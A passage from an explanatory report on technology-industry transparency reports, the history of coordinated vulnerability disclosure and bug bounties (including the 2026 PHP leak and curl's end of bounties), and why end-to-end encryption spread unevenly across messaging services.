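X is the clearest case of retreat. Twitter had published detailed reports every six months, the last in July 2022, according to Techdirt's *Elon Musk's ExTwitter Regularly Caves To Censorship Demands*. The next came in September 2024 and reported nearly 5.3 million suspended accounts in six months, compared with 1.6 million in the first half of 2022. X also removed the reports published under its previous owners, according to Access Now's *Ten years of tracking transparency* (2025). It has continued to publish the yearly terrorist-content report that EU law requires, and its *TERREG Report 2025* is the fourth.

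Other changes have been smaller. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) postponed the company's late-2025 figures on government requests for user data by half a year, citing a new publication schedule. *2025 Transparency Reports* (2026) explains that Mozilla switched from two reports a year to one in response to the Digital Services Act. Mozilla still publishes a separate worldwide report with data that the act does not require.

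Mandatory reporting has therefore added to voluntary reporting more than it has replaced it. But Ross heard that legal duties had weakened support for voluntary reports inside some companies, especially small ones with few staff, and had strengthened a culture of transparency in others. She does not say how many companies fell into each group. X's record suggests that a legal duty is harder for a new owner to drop than a voluntary practice, but it protects only the figures that the law requires.

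Meanwhile, AI companies have begun publishing the original kind of transparency report, on government requests for user data. Anthropic published its first in 2024, according to Access Now's index. OpenAI reported receiving 224 government requests for information such as account details, 75 for the content of users' data and ten emergency requests in the second half of 2025. Ross points out that transparency reports do not yet seem to show whether a government has asked a company to change an AI model's training data or safeguards.

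## How did companies come to welcome and pay for reports of security flaws?

In the 1990s, software companies usually ignored people who reported security flaws, and sometimes had lawyers write to them. By the end of 2016, Google, Facebook, Microsoft, Apple and the US Defense Department all paid for such reports. Rules on disclosure came first, because finders could embarrass a company by publishing what they knew. Netscape offered payment in 1995, but most large companies waited until after 2010 to do so. AI has since made flaws much easier to find and junk reports much easier to write, which strains both the disclosure rules and the payment programs.

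### From lawsuits to deadlines

A software maker has little reason to hurry to fix a flaw that no customer knows about. In 1993, people who found flaws began posting them in full to a mailing list called Bugtraq, sometimes with working attack code. The maker then had to rush out a fix before attackers on the list used the flaw.

Some companies instead took action against people who found flaws. In 2005 Michael Lynn resigned from the security firm ISS so that he could explain at a conference how an attacker might take over Cisco's routers, which direct much of the internet's traffic. Cisco had his slides cut out of the printed conference books, then joined ISS in suing him. Lynn settled by agreeing not to discuss the subject again.

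By then several people had tried to write down what finders and makers owed each other. They disagreed mainly about how long a finder should wait before making a flaw public.

| Policy | Time the maker gets |
| --- | --- |
| RFPolicy, by a hacker known as Rain Forest Puppy (2000) | Five working days to reply, or the finder may publish |
| CERT/CC (2000) | 45 days, with or without a fix |
| Internet draft by Steve Christey and Chris Wysopal (2002) | 7 days to reply, about 30 to fix |
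| Google's Project Zero (2014) | 90 days |
| Zero Day Initiative, a company that buys flaws | 120 days |

Christey and Wysopal withdrew their draft after members of the internet's main standards body objected that the body should not regulate how people behave. Sophos, a security company, describes Project Zero's 90-day wait as the midpoint between CERT's and the Zero Day Initiative's. No single wait suits every product, because a company can repair its own website in an afternoon, while a fix for a phone chip has to pass through every phone maker that uses the chip.

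Microsoft long favoured "responsible disclosure", under which whoever found a flaw kept it private until a fix was ready, however long that took. The name implied that anyone who published sooner was irresponsible. In June 2010 Tavis Ormandy, a Google engineer, published a flaw in Windows XP five days after reporting it to Microsoft. The next month Google's security staff argued for a limit of about 60 days on serious flaws. In the same week Microsoft announced that it would replace the term "responsible" with the more neutral "coordinated" disclosure, though it still rejected fixed deadlines.

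International standards followed in 2013 and 2014. ISO/IEC 30111 describes how a company should investigate and fix a reported flaw, and ISO/IEC 29147 covers how it should receive reports and tell the public. Neither sets a deadline, so a company could follow both and still take a year to fix a flaw. But the standards made the basic arrangement respectable, and legislators later borrowed from them.

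### Project Zero's 90 days

Google set up Project Zero in 2014 to look for unknown flaws in widely used products, whoever made them. Each report Project Zero sends to a company states that the flaw is subject to a 90-day deadline, according to Mayersen's *Over 95% of the 1,600 vulnerabilities discovered by Google's Project Zero*.

Suppose the team reports a flaw in a phone's graphics chip on 1 March. Under the current rules, the disclosure would run like this:

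1. By about 8 March, Project Zero publishes the chip maker's name, the product, the date of the report and the deadline, but nothing about how the flaw works.
2. If the chip maker releases a fix on 10 April, Project Zero publishes the technical details on 10 May, which leaves 30 days for people to install it.
3. If there is no fix by 30 May, Project Zero publishes the details anyway.
4. If the chip maker needs only a little longer, it can ask for a grace period, which ends on 13 June.

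The team adjusted these rules as it saw how companies responded. In January 2015 it published a Windows flaw two days before Microsoft was due to release the fix, although Microsoft had asked it to wait. Google added the 14-day grace period a month later. Until 2020 the team could publish as soon as a fix came out, so customers of companies that fixed flaws quickly had less time to update. Willis (2020) announced a trial in which the team would wait the full 90 days even if a fix came out sooner, in the hope that companies would write more thorough fixes and more customers would install them. *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (2025) explains the 30-day rule that replaced this policy.

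The early notice, which tells the public that a report exists, is newer. Willis (2025) argued that a flaw is fixed for a phone's owner only when the owner installs the patch, not when the chip maker sends it to the phone maker. The notice is meant to hurry the companies between the chip maker and the owner.

In February 2015, Google (2015) reported that companies had fixed 85% of 154 flaws within Project Zero's 90-day deadline, and 95% of the 73 that the team had both reported and seen fixed since 1 October 2014. The 95% figure was almost bound to be high, because fewer than five months had passed and only a flaw reported in the first weeks of that period could have taken more than 90 days to fix and still been counted.

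The 97.5% figure quoted in AskWoody's *Google Project Zero* has a different problem, which is that it includes flaws fixed during the grace period after the 90-day deadline. Of 1,434 flaws over about four and a half years, companies fixed 1,224 (85%) within 90 days and another 174 during the grace period. Project Zero published the remaining 36 with no fix available. The share fixed within 90 days was no higher than in 2015.

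Later figures suggest that companies got faster at fixing flaws. They took an average of 52 days in 2021, down from about 80 three years earlier (Schoen, 2022). Security Affairs' *Organizations are addressing zero-day vulnerabilities more quickly, says Google* adds that only one fix missed its deadline that year and that 14% used the grace period. Of the 376 flaws that Project Zero reported between 2019 and 2021, companies had fixed 351 and declined to fix 14. Just under half of the reports went to Microsoft (96) and Apple (85).

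Schoen warns that the team's researchers choose their own targets, so a change in what they study could shift the averages as much as a change in companies' conduct. There is also no comparison group of similar flaws reported without a deadline. Still, the deadline probably contributed to the improvement, because it gave companies a date to work to when they had previously decided for themselves whether a fix was urgent.

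### Fifteen years in which few companies paid

In 1983 Hunter & Ready, a Silicon Valley startup, offered a Volkswagen Beetle to anyone who found a bug in its operating system. Communications of the ACM's *Bounties Mount for Bugs* traces bug bounties to this joking offer. Netscape ran the first programme that resembles a modern one. Jarrett Ridlinghafer, a support engineer there, noticed that users were already finding bugs in the company's browser and posting their own fixes, and he persuaded managers to reward them. Infosec Institute's *Getting Paid for Breaking Things* dates the launch to 10 October 1995 and gives a reported initial budget of $50,000.

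| Start | Organisation | What the programme first covered | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1995 | Netscape | Test version of one browser | Cash or goods |
| 2004 | Mozilla | Critical flaws in Firefox | Up to $500 |
| January 2010 | Google | Chrome (web services from November) | Up to $1,337 |
| 2011 | Facebook | Its social network | From $500 |
| June 2013 | Microsoft | Test version of Internet Explorer 11; new ways to defeat Windows 8.1's defences | Up to $100,000 |
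| Spring 2016 | US Defense Department | Five public websites, for under a month | Varied |
| 2016 | Apple | Parts of the iPhone's software and iCloud, by invitation | Up to $200,000 |

Netscape was the first to pay, but for years hardly any companies followed. Mozilla, the next browser maker to pay, had grown out of Netscape and needed outside money to start its program, which came from the entrepreneur Mark Shuttleworth and the software company Linspire. Netscape's example alone did not put pressure on other companies, perhaps because customers could not see whether a company paid for reports, and they did not leave Windows over Microsoft's lack of a bounty.

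The early programmes were also narrow, and three of the first four were for browsers. Browsers were a sensible place to start, because a hacker can attack one on a computer at home without touching anyone else's data. Looking for flaws in Facebook means probing a live service that holds other people's messages, so Facebook had to decide which kinds of break-in it would tolerate.

Meanwhile, brokers had started buying reports of flaws in other companies' products. iDefense, a security firm, began in 2002, and the Zero Day Initiative in 2005. Brokers used the reports to protect their own customers and passed them on to the products' makers. At a hacking contest in 2007, the Zero Day Initiative offered a flat $10,000 for flaws in Apple's Mac software, when Apple itself paid nothing for them.

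### Why Microsoft gave in

Katie Moussouris, who created Microsoft's bounty programme, has described how long it took to persuade the company to pay for reports of security flaws. Around 2010, its executives vowed never to do so. Researchers were already sending Microsoft several hundred thousand reports a year for free, so the benefit of paying was unclear.

Moussouris's first argument was about cost. She calculated that even at $5,000 per flaw, Microsoft could pay for reports on three versions each of Windows, Office and Internet Explorer for under $1.9 million. That was less than it cost to build and test a single emergency patch. The executives were not persuaded, because paying nothing for reports was still cheaper.

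The growth of the brokers persuaded Microsoft to pay for reports. The Zero Day Initiative also gave Microsoft its flaws for free, but it would publish them after 120 days, so Microsoft no longer controlled the timetable. Microsoft's security leaders told Moussouris they would pay if she could show that more flaws were arriving through brokers with deadlines than directly from researchers. She needed at least two years of data to establish a trend, and she found one for Internet Explorer.

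Microsoft's programme opened on 26 June 2013. In the first 30 days, Microsoft paid less than $28,000 for 18 reports of medium- or high-severity flaws in the test version of Internet Explorer, which it could fix before most customers had the browser. Reports sent directly to Microsoft again outnumbered those that came through brokers, and in the year to June 2023 the company paid $13.8 million to more than 345 researchers.

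This account comes from Moussouris, who won the argument and now runs a company that advises on such programmes. It does fit the timing, though, and it links disclosure deadlines to payments for flaws, which are easy to treat separately. In her telling, Microsoft began to pay for flaws because outsiders had set deadlines for disclosing them. Google needed little persuading. She recalls that a friend there got approval with a short blog post and a budget proposal.

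### Apple waits, Oracle refuses

By 2016 Apple was a clear holdout among the largest consumer technology companies in not paying for reports of security flaws. Cost cannot explain the delay, because Apple was one of the richest companies in the world, unlike the small websites that put off HTTPS, for which the price of a certificate mattered a great deal. When Apple did begin paying, its top reward of $200,000 was among the highest anywhere, though a broker called Zerodium had already offered $1 million for a way to break into an iPhone.

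When Apple began paying for reports in 2016, it admitted only a few dozen researchers, by invitation. It said that companies with older programmes had advised it to start with a small group. Apple seems to have worried more about receiving many poor reports than about paying for good ones. Researchers outside the group had no claim to payment until December 2019, when Apple opened the programme to everyone and raised the top reward to $1 million. A table of adopters that lists Apple under 2016 is therefore more than three years too early for most researchers.

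Oracle, which sells databases to large organisations, rejected the idea of welcoming and paying for outside reports. In a blog post in August 2015, its security chief, Mary Ann Davidson, wrote that Oracle's own staff found 87% of its flaws and outside researchers about 3%, so a bounty would spend money on a tiny part of the problem. She also told customers that examining Oracle's code for flaws broke their licence. Oracle took the post down within a day, saying it did not reflect the company's beliefs. The 3% figure is weak evidence against bounties, since researchers are less likely to look for flaws in products whose maker won't pay them and may accuse them of breaking a contract.

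### How platforms made it cheaper to join

A company that announces a bounty has to read every report, reproduce the flaw, weed out duplicates and pay people in dozens of countries. Most companies lacked the staff Google had for this work, but from 2012 they could hire HackerOne or Bugcrowd, platforms that handle the reports and already have hackers signed up. By 2018 each platform had more than 100,000 hackers. Twitter, Slack and Pinterest outsourced their programmes to these platforms. Infosec Institute reports that Slack paid researchers a little over $210,000 in three years.

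By 2018 HackerOne ran about 1,000 programmes and Bugcrowd about 800. HackerOne's customers paid out $12 million in 2017 and resolved 27,000 flaws, an average of under $450 per flaw. About a quarter of the reports were about high or critical flaws.

The platforms also let companies try the practice privately. Haddix (2016), in *The Bug Bounty Model*, counted more than 600 public programmes at the end of 2016, but added that most programmes were open only to invited hackers. Haddix worked for Bugcrowd and had an interest in making bounties sound normal. Private programmes nevertheless make adopters hard to count, because public lists miss most programmes. Outsiders also cannot judge the terms of the private ones.

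The Defense Department's pilot on HackerOne, called Hack the Pentagon, reassured more cautious organisations. A bank's lawyers, for example, had a harder time objecting to such a program once the military had invited outside hackers to attack its websites. Ash Carter, then defense secretary, estimated that finding the same flaws without the hackers would have cost over $1 million, several times what the department paid.

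Even so, few companies outside the technology industry invited reports of flaws. In 2017, 94% of the companies on the Forbes list of the 2,000 largest public firms had no channel for receiving such reports, paid or unpaid.

### Did the money buy better security?

The most careful early study is *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (2013) by Matthew Finifter, Devdatta Akhawe and David Wagner of the University of California, Berkeley. They collected three years of payments and security notices for Chrome and Firefox. Google paid about $580,000 in 501 bounties, and Mozilla about $570,000 in 190. Rewarded reports accounted for 28% of the fixed flaws listed in Chrome's notices and 24% of those in Firefox's.

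Over three years, each programme cost about as much as employing one full-time security researcher. One researcher would be very unlikely to find a quarter of a browser's flaws, so bounties seem to be good value. But the comparison leaves out the cost of the staff who check the reports, and some finders would have reported their flaws without payment, as they did to Microsoft.

The study also suggests that how rewards are set matters. Mozilla paid a flat $3,000, while Google paid much less for most flaws but far more for a few exceptional ones. Google got more than twice as many reports for about the same money. But the study compared only two browsers, so something other than the rewards may explain the difference.

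In *Hacking for Good* (2021), Kiran Sridhar and Ming Ng used HackerOne's data to estimate how hackers respond to larger rewards. Raising rewards by 10% brought in only 1% to 2% more valid reports. A company's revenue and fame also made little difference to the number of reports, so a small firm can run a useful programme without outbidding Google. Programmes received fewer valid reports as they aged, perhaps because hackers had already found the easy flaws.

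These studies count flaws found and fixed, but none measures whether customers suffered fewer break-ins. Fixing flaws is a step towards preventing break-ins, but removing a hundred from a product that has thousands may barely hinder an attacker.

### Paying for silence

A bounty gives the company something to bargain with, and some companies have used it to keep flaws secret. As early as 2002, iDefense's payments depended partly on whether the finder agreed not to disclose the details. In 2017 Kevin Finisterre discovered that DJI, a Chinese drone maker, had exposed the keys to its customers' cloud storage, which held images of passports and driving licences. DJI offered him $30,000 on condition that he sign a non-disclosure agreement. Finisterre says the company also suggested that he might have broken US computer crime law. He turned down the money and made his story public.

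In 2016 hackers stole data on 57 million Uber riders and drivers and demanded payment. Uber paid them $100,000 through its bounty programme, had them sign non-disclosure agreements and told neither the public nor regulators for a year. A jury convicted its former security chief, Joe Sullivan, of obstructing a federal investigation and concealing a crime.

Defenders of bounties can fairly reply that Uber's payment was a ransom processed as a bounty. DJI's offer is harder to dismiss because DJI made it through a real bounty programme, in response to a real report. Casey Ellis, Bugcrowd's founder, has called for contracts that protect good-faith hackers from legal action. Such a contract would have removed the legal threat against Finisterre, but not the requirement that he stay silent. An agreed publication date would address that requirement directly.

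Companies may also use a bounty as a cheap substitute for writing safer software. The browser figures count against this as a general claim, since roughly three quarters of the listed flaws were found without a bounty and both browser makers had strong security teams. The figures are weaker evidence about a company that has no such team and buys a programme from a platform. That company may keep paying for reports of the same kind of mistake.

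### When anyone can write a report

curl is a free tool for transferring data, built into a vast number of devices and maintained by a small team. It had paid for flaws through HackerOne since April 2019. *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) announced that payments would stop on 31 January 2026, because the maintainers could not keep up with bad reports, many of them written by AI.

Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, had tried gentler remedies first. According to LWN, a Linux news site, he added a form that asked people whether they had used AI. After three or four said yes, everyone stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming helped a little. TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* reported that the project would still accept reports but no longer pay for them.

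*curl Removes Bug Bounties* notes that Stenberg knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to corrections, so he was not objecting to AI as such. The problem was that a bounty rewards a lucky guess, and with AI, guessing took almost no effort. A report that takes a minute to send may take up a maintainer's afternoon. Apple's caution in 2016 looks wiser given this problem.

The team that maintains PHP, the language behind an estimated 70% of websites, also faces a flood of reports. *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026) describes a small group of volunteers and contractors who read each report and try to reproduce it before judging it. Between July and mid-October 2026, they published 15 flaws and worked through more than 100 reports that were wrong, duplicated or impossible to reproduce.

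### The PHP leak of October 2026

One of the good reports became the hardest test yet of coordinated disclosure. The dates below come mainly from the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) and Moussouris's *PHP2Shell* (2026). Times are in UTC.

| Date | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| 30 July | Calif, a security firm, begins an audit of PHP under an OpenAI programme |
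| 11 August | Calif reports a flaw that lets a stranger run code on a server; OpenAI reports the same cause |
| 24 August | Wiz, another security firm, reports further ways to exploit it |
| 18 September | OpenAI reports more |
| 17 October | Researchers see the first attempted attacks |
| 20 October, about 15:00 | The flaws' official reference numbers circulate online; PHP brings the release forward by a day |
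| 21 October, 07:41 | Chainguard, a software supplier, publishes fixed versions |
| 21 October, about 14:00 | PHP publishes the fix for everyone |
| 22 October | The original date for disclosure |

PHP's developers had seen the first signs of the problem in 2024, but nobody knew then how to exploit it. They disagreed about the best fix and repeatedly put it off, which the PHP Foundation calls a structural failure. Calif's working attack settled the disagreement, and the planned disclosure would have come 72 days later, well within Project Zero's limit.

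Most of the delay after August had a good reason. In the interview *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure* (Barnes, 2026), Dusch, of the foundation, explained that PHP publishes source code, which others turn into the software that servers run. Debian, Ubuntu, Red Hat and many others needed time to prepare their versions. Firewall companies such as Cloudflare also needed warning so they could shield sites whose owners were slow to update. Warning more parties meant that more sites would be protected when the fix came out, but it also raised the risk of a leak.

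Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean* reports that the person who leaked the news did so by accident, unaware of any restriction. Calif mistakenly posted a video of the attack half an hour after PHP announced the earlier release. *How the security community found the PHP flaws* (Krazit, 2026) reports that many sites went offline as a precaution while they waited for the fix.

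Chainguard had received the patch early on condition that it wait, but it deliberately published more than six hours before everyone else. Its chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said that the agreement no longer applied once attacks had begun. The foundation replied that it had found no working public exploit. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) gives Lorenc some support by dating the first attempts to 17 October, but attempts alone don't show that anyone had a working exploit. Chainguard's customers gained a few hours of protection. Everyone else was still exposed while attackers could study the fix to work out the flaw, which Dusch says they can now do much faster.

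The feared mass break-ins had not happened by 26 October, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. One laboratory had logged more than 50,000 attempted attacks from over 600 addresses, and another researcher had recorded 35 successful attacks on decoy servers set up to be easy targets. No organisation had publicly reported a successful attack.

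Moussouris compares the case with a 2008 flaw in the system that translates website names into addresses. Dan Kaminsky, who found it, asked other researchers not to speculate in public, and the details stayed secret until 13 days after the patches came out. That approach depended on the community being small and on flaws being hard to work out from a hint. Lorenc says that when one of the PHP researchers mentioned a bug was coming, his team used a leading AI model to find the flaws that same night.

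If that becomes common, Project Zero's early notices will be riskier than they were when it introduced them in 2025. A notice names the product and confirms that it has a serious flaw, which may be enough for a capable model to find the flaw. Shorter deadlines would leave less time for a secret to leak, but PHP's suppliers needed much of the time they had.

### What the law now requires

Reporting rules under the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act took effect on 11 September 2026, while PHP's developers were still working on their fix. A company that sells digital products in the EU must warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in one of them. It must send fuller details within 72 hours of learning this, and a final report within 14 days of having a fix.

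The duty applies only once attackers have used a flaw, so a private report like Calif's in August would not trigger it. Governments therefore hear about fewer unfixed flaws, but the ones they do hear about are the most dangerous. In 2023 dozens of security specialists, including Moussouris, warned in an open letter that the duty would create a store of unpatched flaws for spies and criminals to steal. The PHP leak makes their concern easier to understand, although none of the known leaks came from a government.

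The act's requirement that companies have a disclosure policy applies from December 2027. The act does not require anyone to pay for reports.

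## Why did end-to-end encryption spread so unevenly?

Unlike HTTPS, end-to-end encryption stops a company from reading its own users' messages, so companies have more to lose by adopting it. Apple built it into iMessage in 2011, but Facebook Messenger made it the default only at the end of 2023, and TikTok has decided against it. Meta has removed it from Instagram, and Apple has withdrawn one form of it in Britain. Some governments also oppose it. The White House told federal websites to use HTTPS, but the British government secretly ordered Apple to keep the ability to read what its customers store.

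### What the provider gives up

Suppose Ana sends Ben a photo through an end-to-end encrypted app. In simplified form, this is what happens:

1. Ben's phone has already made two matching keys. It gave the public key to the provider's server and kept the private key to itself.
2. Ana's phone fetches Ben's public key and uses it to scramble the photo.
3. The server passes the scrambled photo on, or holds it until Ben's phone is online.
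4. Ben's phone unscrambles the photo with the private key.

The provider knows that Ana sent Ben something, when, and roughly how large it was, but it can't see the photo. A dishonest provider could give Ana a false key in place of Ben's. WhatsApp therefore lets two users compare a 60-digit code, which won't match if someone has swapped the keys.

The provider can no longer check the photo against a list of known child-abuse images, or warn Ben that a message looks like a scam. It can't search his old messages on its servers. If police bring a warrant for the conversation, the provider can hand over account names and times but not the content. And if Ben loses his phone, the provider can't simply send his messages to a new one. Meta (2026) lists restoring old messages on new devices among the common product goals that encryption makes difficult. The provider can still see a message if Ben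 reports it.

### Many apps had it, but few large ones made it the default

End-to-end encryption was already old when the largest services adopted it. Gupta notes that Jabber, a chat system Edward Snowden used, had offered it for years, and that 21 of 37 messaging apps surveyed in November 2014 had it. But as late as July 2015, setting up a secure Jabber chat required following long, complicated instructions.

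| Service | Offered as an option | On by default |
| --- | --- | --- |
| iMessage | | 2011 |
| Telegram | 2013 | |
| WhatsApp | | November 2014 (Android text messages) to April 2016 (everything) |
| Viber | | April 2016 |
| Facebook Messenger | 2016 | From December 2023 (personal chats) |
| Google Messages | | 2021 (one-to-one chats between Android phones) |
| Apple's iCloud backups and photos | 2022; withdrawn in the UK in 2025 | |
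| X | 2023, at first for paying users | |
| Instagram | By 2024, in some regions; removed in May 2026 | |
| Texts between iPhone and Android | | From May 2026, if the carrier supports it |
| TikTok, WeChat | Not offered | Not offered |

Viber, which had 823 million users, announced end-to-end encryption on 19 April 2016, 14 days after WhatsApp finished rolling out its own. Two weeks is far too short to build such a system, and Viber said it had been working on it for a long time. But WhatsApp's plan had been public for 17 months by then, so competition may have started Viber's project, or it may only have set the date of the announcement.

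### A free design to copy

WhatsApp adopted encryption that a small group called Open Whisper Systems had already developed. The group had spent three years on what became the Signal protocol, a set of rules for exchanging keys and scrambling messages, and had published it for anyone to use. moxie0, one of the group's developers, wrote in *Open Whisper Systems partners with WhatsApp to provide end-to-end encryption* (2014) that the group hoped open protocols and simple software libraries would lead other companies to adopt it too.

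Using Signal's existing protocol spared companies an expensive and risky part of adding end-to-end encryption. Encryption is easy to get subtly wrong, and a company that designs its own must find specialists to build it and others to check it. Meta later used the same protocol in Messenger and Instagram. Gupta argues that Signal gave companies a ready-made solution once they had decided to encrypt, but doubts that it persuaded them to do so.

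The rest of the work was still considerable. WhatsApp worked with the group for half a year before the first announcement, then took until April 2016 to cover group chats, attachments and calls on seven mobile platforms. In *WhatsApp's Signal Protocol integration is now complete* (2016), moxie0 describes a safeguard for the changeover. Once WhatsApp detected that a contact's app supported encryption, it no longer sent that contact anything unencrypted, so an attacker could not trigger a return to unencrypted messages.

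### Why texts between iPhone and Android took until 2026

WhatsApp could adopt end-to-end encryption because one company wrote the software at both ends of every chat. A text from an iPhone to an Android phone passes between apps made by two rivals, so neither Apple nor Google could encrypt it alone.

For years, texts between iPhones and Android phones travelled as SMS, which is never encrypted. In 2024 Apple began supporting RCS, the intended replacement for SMS. This improved photo quality, but messages between the two kinds of phone were still not encrypted. Encryption came only after Apple and Google both supported Universal Profile 3.0, a common specification from the mobile industry's trade body, the GSMA. Apple released the necessary update, iOS 26.5, in May 2026, according to *Victory! End-to-End Encrypted RCS Comes to Apple and Android Chats* (Klosowski, 2026). Klosowski works for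 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), whose "Encrypt It Already" campaign had pressed both companies to act.

The arrangement still depends on phone carriers and on everyone in the chat having recent software. In *Is your secure iMessage conversation actually secure?* (2026), Fleishman describes how adding one person with an older device to an encrypted group switched the whole conversation to unencrypted RCS, with only a line of small grey text as notice. WhatsApp's safeguard against reverting to unencrypted messages is much harder to apply here, because refusing to send them would cut off everyone whose phone or carrier does not yet support encryption.

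### Messenger's seven years

Meta controlled the software at both ends of a Messenger conversation, could use the free encryption protocol, and already owned WhatsApp, whose engineers had added end-to-end encryption to their own app. Yet Meta took seven years to make end-to-end encryption the default on Messenger after first offering it as an option.

Part of the reason was technical. WhatsApp kept messages on people's phones, but Messenger had always stored them on Meta's servers, so users could log in on another device and read their old conversations. With end-to-end encryption, the servers would hold only encrypted text, and the other device would have no key to read it. Meta's *Building end-to-end security for Messenger* (2023) describes the solution, which keeps the encrypted messages on Meta's servers and the keys under the user's control. Users can protect their stored history with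 a recovery code. Meta's *The HSM-based Backup Key Vault* (2026) explains that the company keeps these codes in tamper-resistant hardware that its staff cannot open.

Messenger's engineers also had to redesign well over 100 features that people expected to keep, according to the podcast *Encrypting Facebook Messenger with Jon Millican and Timothy Buck* (2023). A free protocol was therefore only part of what Messenger needed, whereas a bakery's website needed little more than a free certificate to adopt HTTPS.

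Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced the plan to encrypt Messenger and Instagram in March 2019. The company first said the change would come in 2022 at the earliest, then delayed it to 2023, according to a Guardian report quoted in Pixel Envy's *End-to-End Encryption Will Be on by Default in Facebook Messenger*. When Meta made end-to-end encryption the default on Messenger, the head of Messenger said, "we've taken our time to get this right" (Associated Press, *Meta makes end-to-end encryption a default on Facebook Messenger*, 2023). Group chats were still not end-to-end encrypted by default in May 2026.

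Internal documents show that some Meta executives thought the plan to encrypt Messenger was wrong, regardless of whether it was technically feasible. Monika Bickert, the company's head of content policy, wrote in March 2019, "We are about to do a bad thing as a company" (Ammon News, *Meta executive warned Facebook Messenger encryption plan was 'so irresponsible'*). The documents came out in a lawsuit that New Mexico brought over harm to children on Meta's platforms. A jury awarded the state a $375 million penalty, according to the New Mexico Department of Justice, but the case covered much more than encryption.

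### What happened to child-abuse reports

Bickert was worried that end-to-end encryption would reduce reports of child sexual abuse material, because companies can't report images they can't see. US law requires platforms to report any such material they find to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which passes the reports to police.

A Meta briefing from February 2019 estimated that if Messenger had been encrypted the year before, the company's child-exploitation reports would have fallen 65%, from 18.4 million to 6.4 million, according to a Reuters story carried by BusinessWorld. A later version of the briefing added that Meta would have been unable to alert police on its own initiative in 600 child-exploitation cases.

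NCMEC recorded about 7 million fewer incidents of suspected child sexual exploitation in 2024 than in 2023, the largest drop in its history, and attributed most of the drop to Meta turning on encryption (IBTimes UK). A witness in the New Mexico case testified that the quality of reports fell as well, and that about two-thirds of the specialist police units for these crimes stopped accepting Meta's tips for a time because they were so poor (MLex). The witness also said there had been improvement over the last two years or so.

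These figures count reports, and one widely shared image can generate many reports, so 7 million fewer incidents does not mean 7 million undetected crimes. But it's much more likely that police lost leads than that abuse fell so sharply in a single year. Sifaoui (2026), who criticises Meta in *Built to fail*, accepts that the trade-off is real.

Defenders of encryption reply that users can still report what they receive. This works well when the recipient objects, as with a scam or an unwanted photo, but it doesn't help when two offenders exchange images, since neither will report the other. A child whom an adult is manipulating may not report it either. Their stronger reply is that encryption also protects everyone else, including children, from hackers, stalkers and dishonest employees. Nobody has counted the harms it prevents for comparison with NCMEC's figures, so the harms of encryption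 are easier to see than its benefits.

TikTok has taken the safety argument against end-to-end encryption furthest. *Your Instagram DMs are no longer encrypted* (Gioino, 2026) quotes a TikTok spokesperson as saying that leaving it out "helps make our platform undesirable" to people who want to share illegal material. TikTok encrypts messages in transit to its servers and in storage, but lets trained staff read them in limited circumstances, such as safety investigations. It is a holdout compared with WhatsApp and Viber, which use end-to-end encryption, but less clearly so compared with Instagram, which has dropped it.

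### Instagram's reversal

In March 2026 Meta announced that Instagram would drop end-to-end encryption on 8 May. Its explanation, quoted by 9to5Google, was that "very few people were opting in".

The EFF replied that low uptake was unsurprising, because turning the feature on took four steps and few people knew it existed. Sifaoui adds that Meta offered it only in some regions. Both points make low uptake poor evidence of what users wanted. Meta could have turned Instagram's encryption on for everybody, as Google had done with HTTPS in Gmail. Meta had said it would, and had already done so with Messenger.

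Critics point to other motives. The Take It Down Act, a 2025 US law, gives platforms 48 hours after a valid request to remove intimate images shared without consent. Enforcement began on 19 May, 11 days after Instagram's change. Brian Long, who runs a security firm, told Gioino that encryption makes such rules harder to follow and stops safety teams from warning people about scams. Sifaoui also mentions the commercial value of readable messages, but says nobody has established that the timing was deliberate. The Act is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Meta kept encryption on WhatsApp and Messenger.

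The contrast between Meta's apps suggests that an optional protection is easier to remove than a default one. Dropping optional end-to-end encryption from Instagram inconvenienced few people, while dropping it from WhatsApp, where it is the default, would affect every user and probably cause an outcry. Or a company may leave a feature optional because it was never fully committed to it. Under either explanation, offering a protection as an option is a weak sign that it will last.

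### Apple's backups and the British order

A message that is unreadable in transit between two phones may still be readable in a backup. By default, Apple encrypts iCloud data but holds the keys in its own data centres. Police with a warrant may therefore be able to obtain messages from a backup that they could not have read in transit.

Apple, which markets itself on privacy, closed most of this gap in 2022 with an option called Advanced Data Protection. It keeps the encryption keys for backups, photos, notes and files on the user's own devices, but doesn't cover email, contacts or calendars. Users must first set up a recovery key or name a contact who can help them regain access, because Apple no longer can. The risk that someone who forgets a password may lose all their photos is a good reason to leave the feature optional.

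In January 2025 the British government served Apple with a technical capability notice, a secret order under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016. According to Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple's appeal against Home Office backdoor* (2025), the notice required Apple to provide access to protected data under a warrant and applied to users worldwide. Apple withdrew Advanced Data Protection from Britain the next month.

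The order angered the US government, which objected that Britain might use it to read Americans' data. President Trump compared it to "something that you hear about with China". By October 2025 Britain had reportedly replaced the order with one covering only British users. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears such cases, dismissed Apple's first challenge because circumstances had changed. Liberty (2026), a human rights group with its own case against the orders, announced in August 2026 that Apple had brought a second challenge.

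On 19 November 2026 the tribunal publicly confirmed that the government had given Apple a notice. Ministers had refused to confirm this for almost two years, arguing that even acknowledging the notice would harm national security. The judges found that an acknowledgement would tell adversaries nothing they could not already learn elsewhere (Martin, *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*, 2026). They have not decided whether the notice is lawful, and a hearing on that is expected in the first half of 2027.

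The government argues that a judge can authorise police to search a suspect's home, car or post, and that online storage should be no different. It says the notice only requires Apple to "maintain the ability" to help, as the company has done for years. Opponents sometimes underrate this argument. Most iCloud users have always stored their data under keys that Apple holds, and a few private companies would otherwise decide which evidence a court can reach. British intelligence officials also argued in 2018 that criminals would not simply switch services once they knew police had access.

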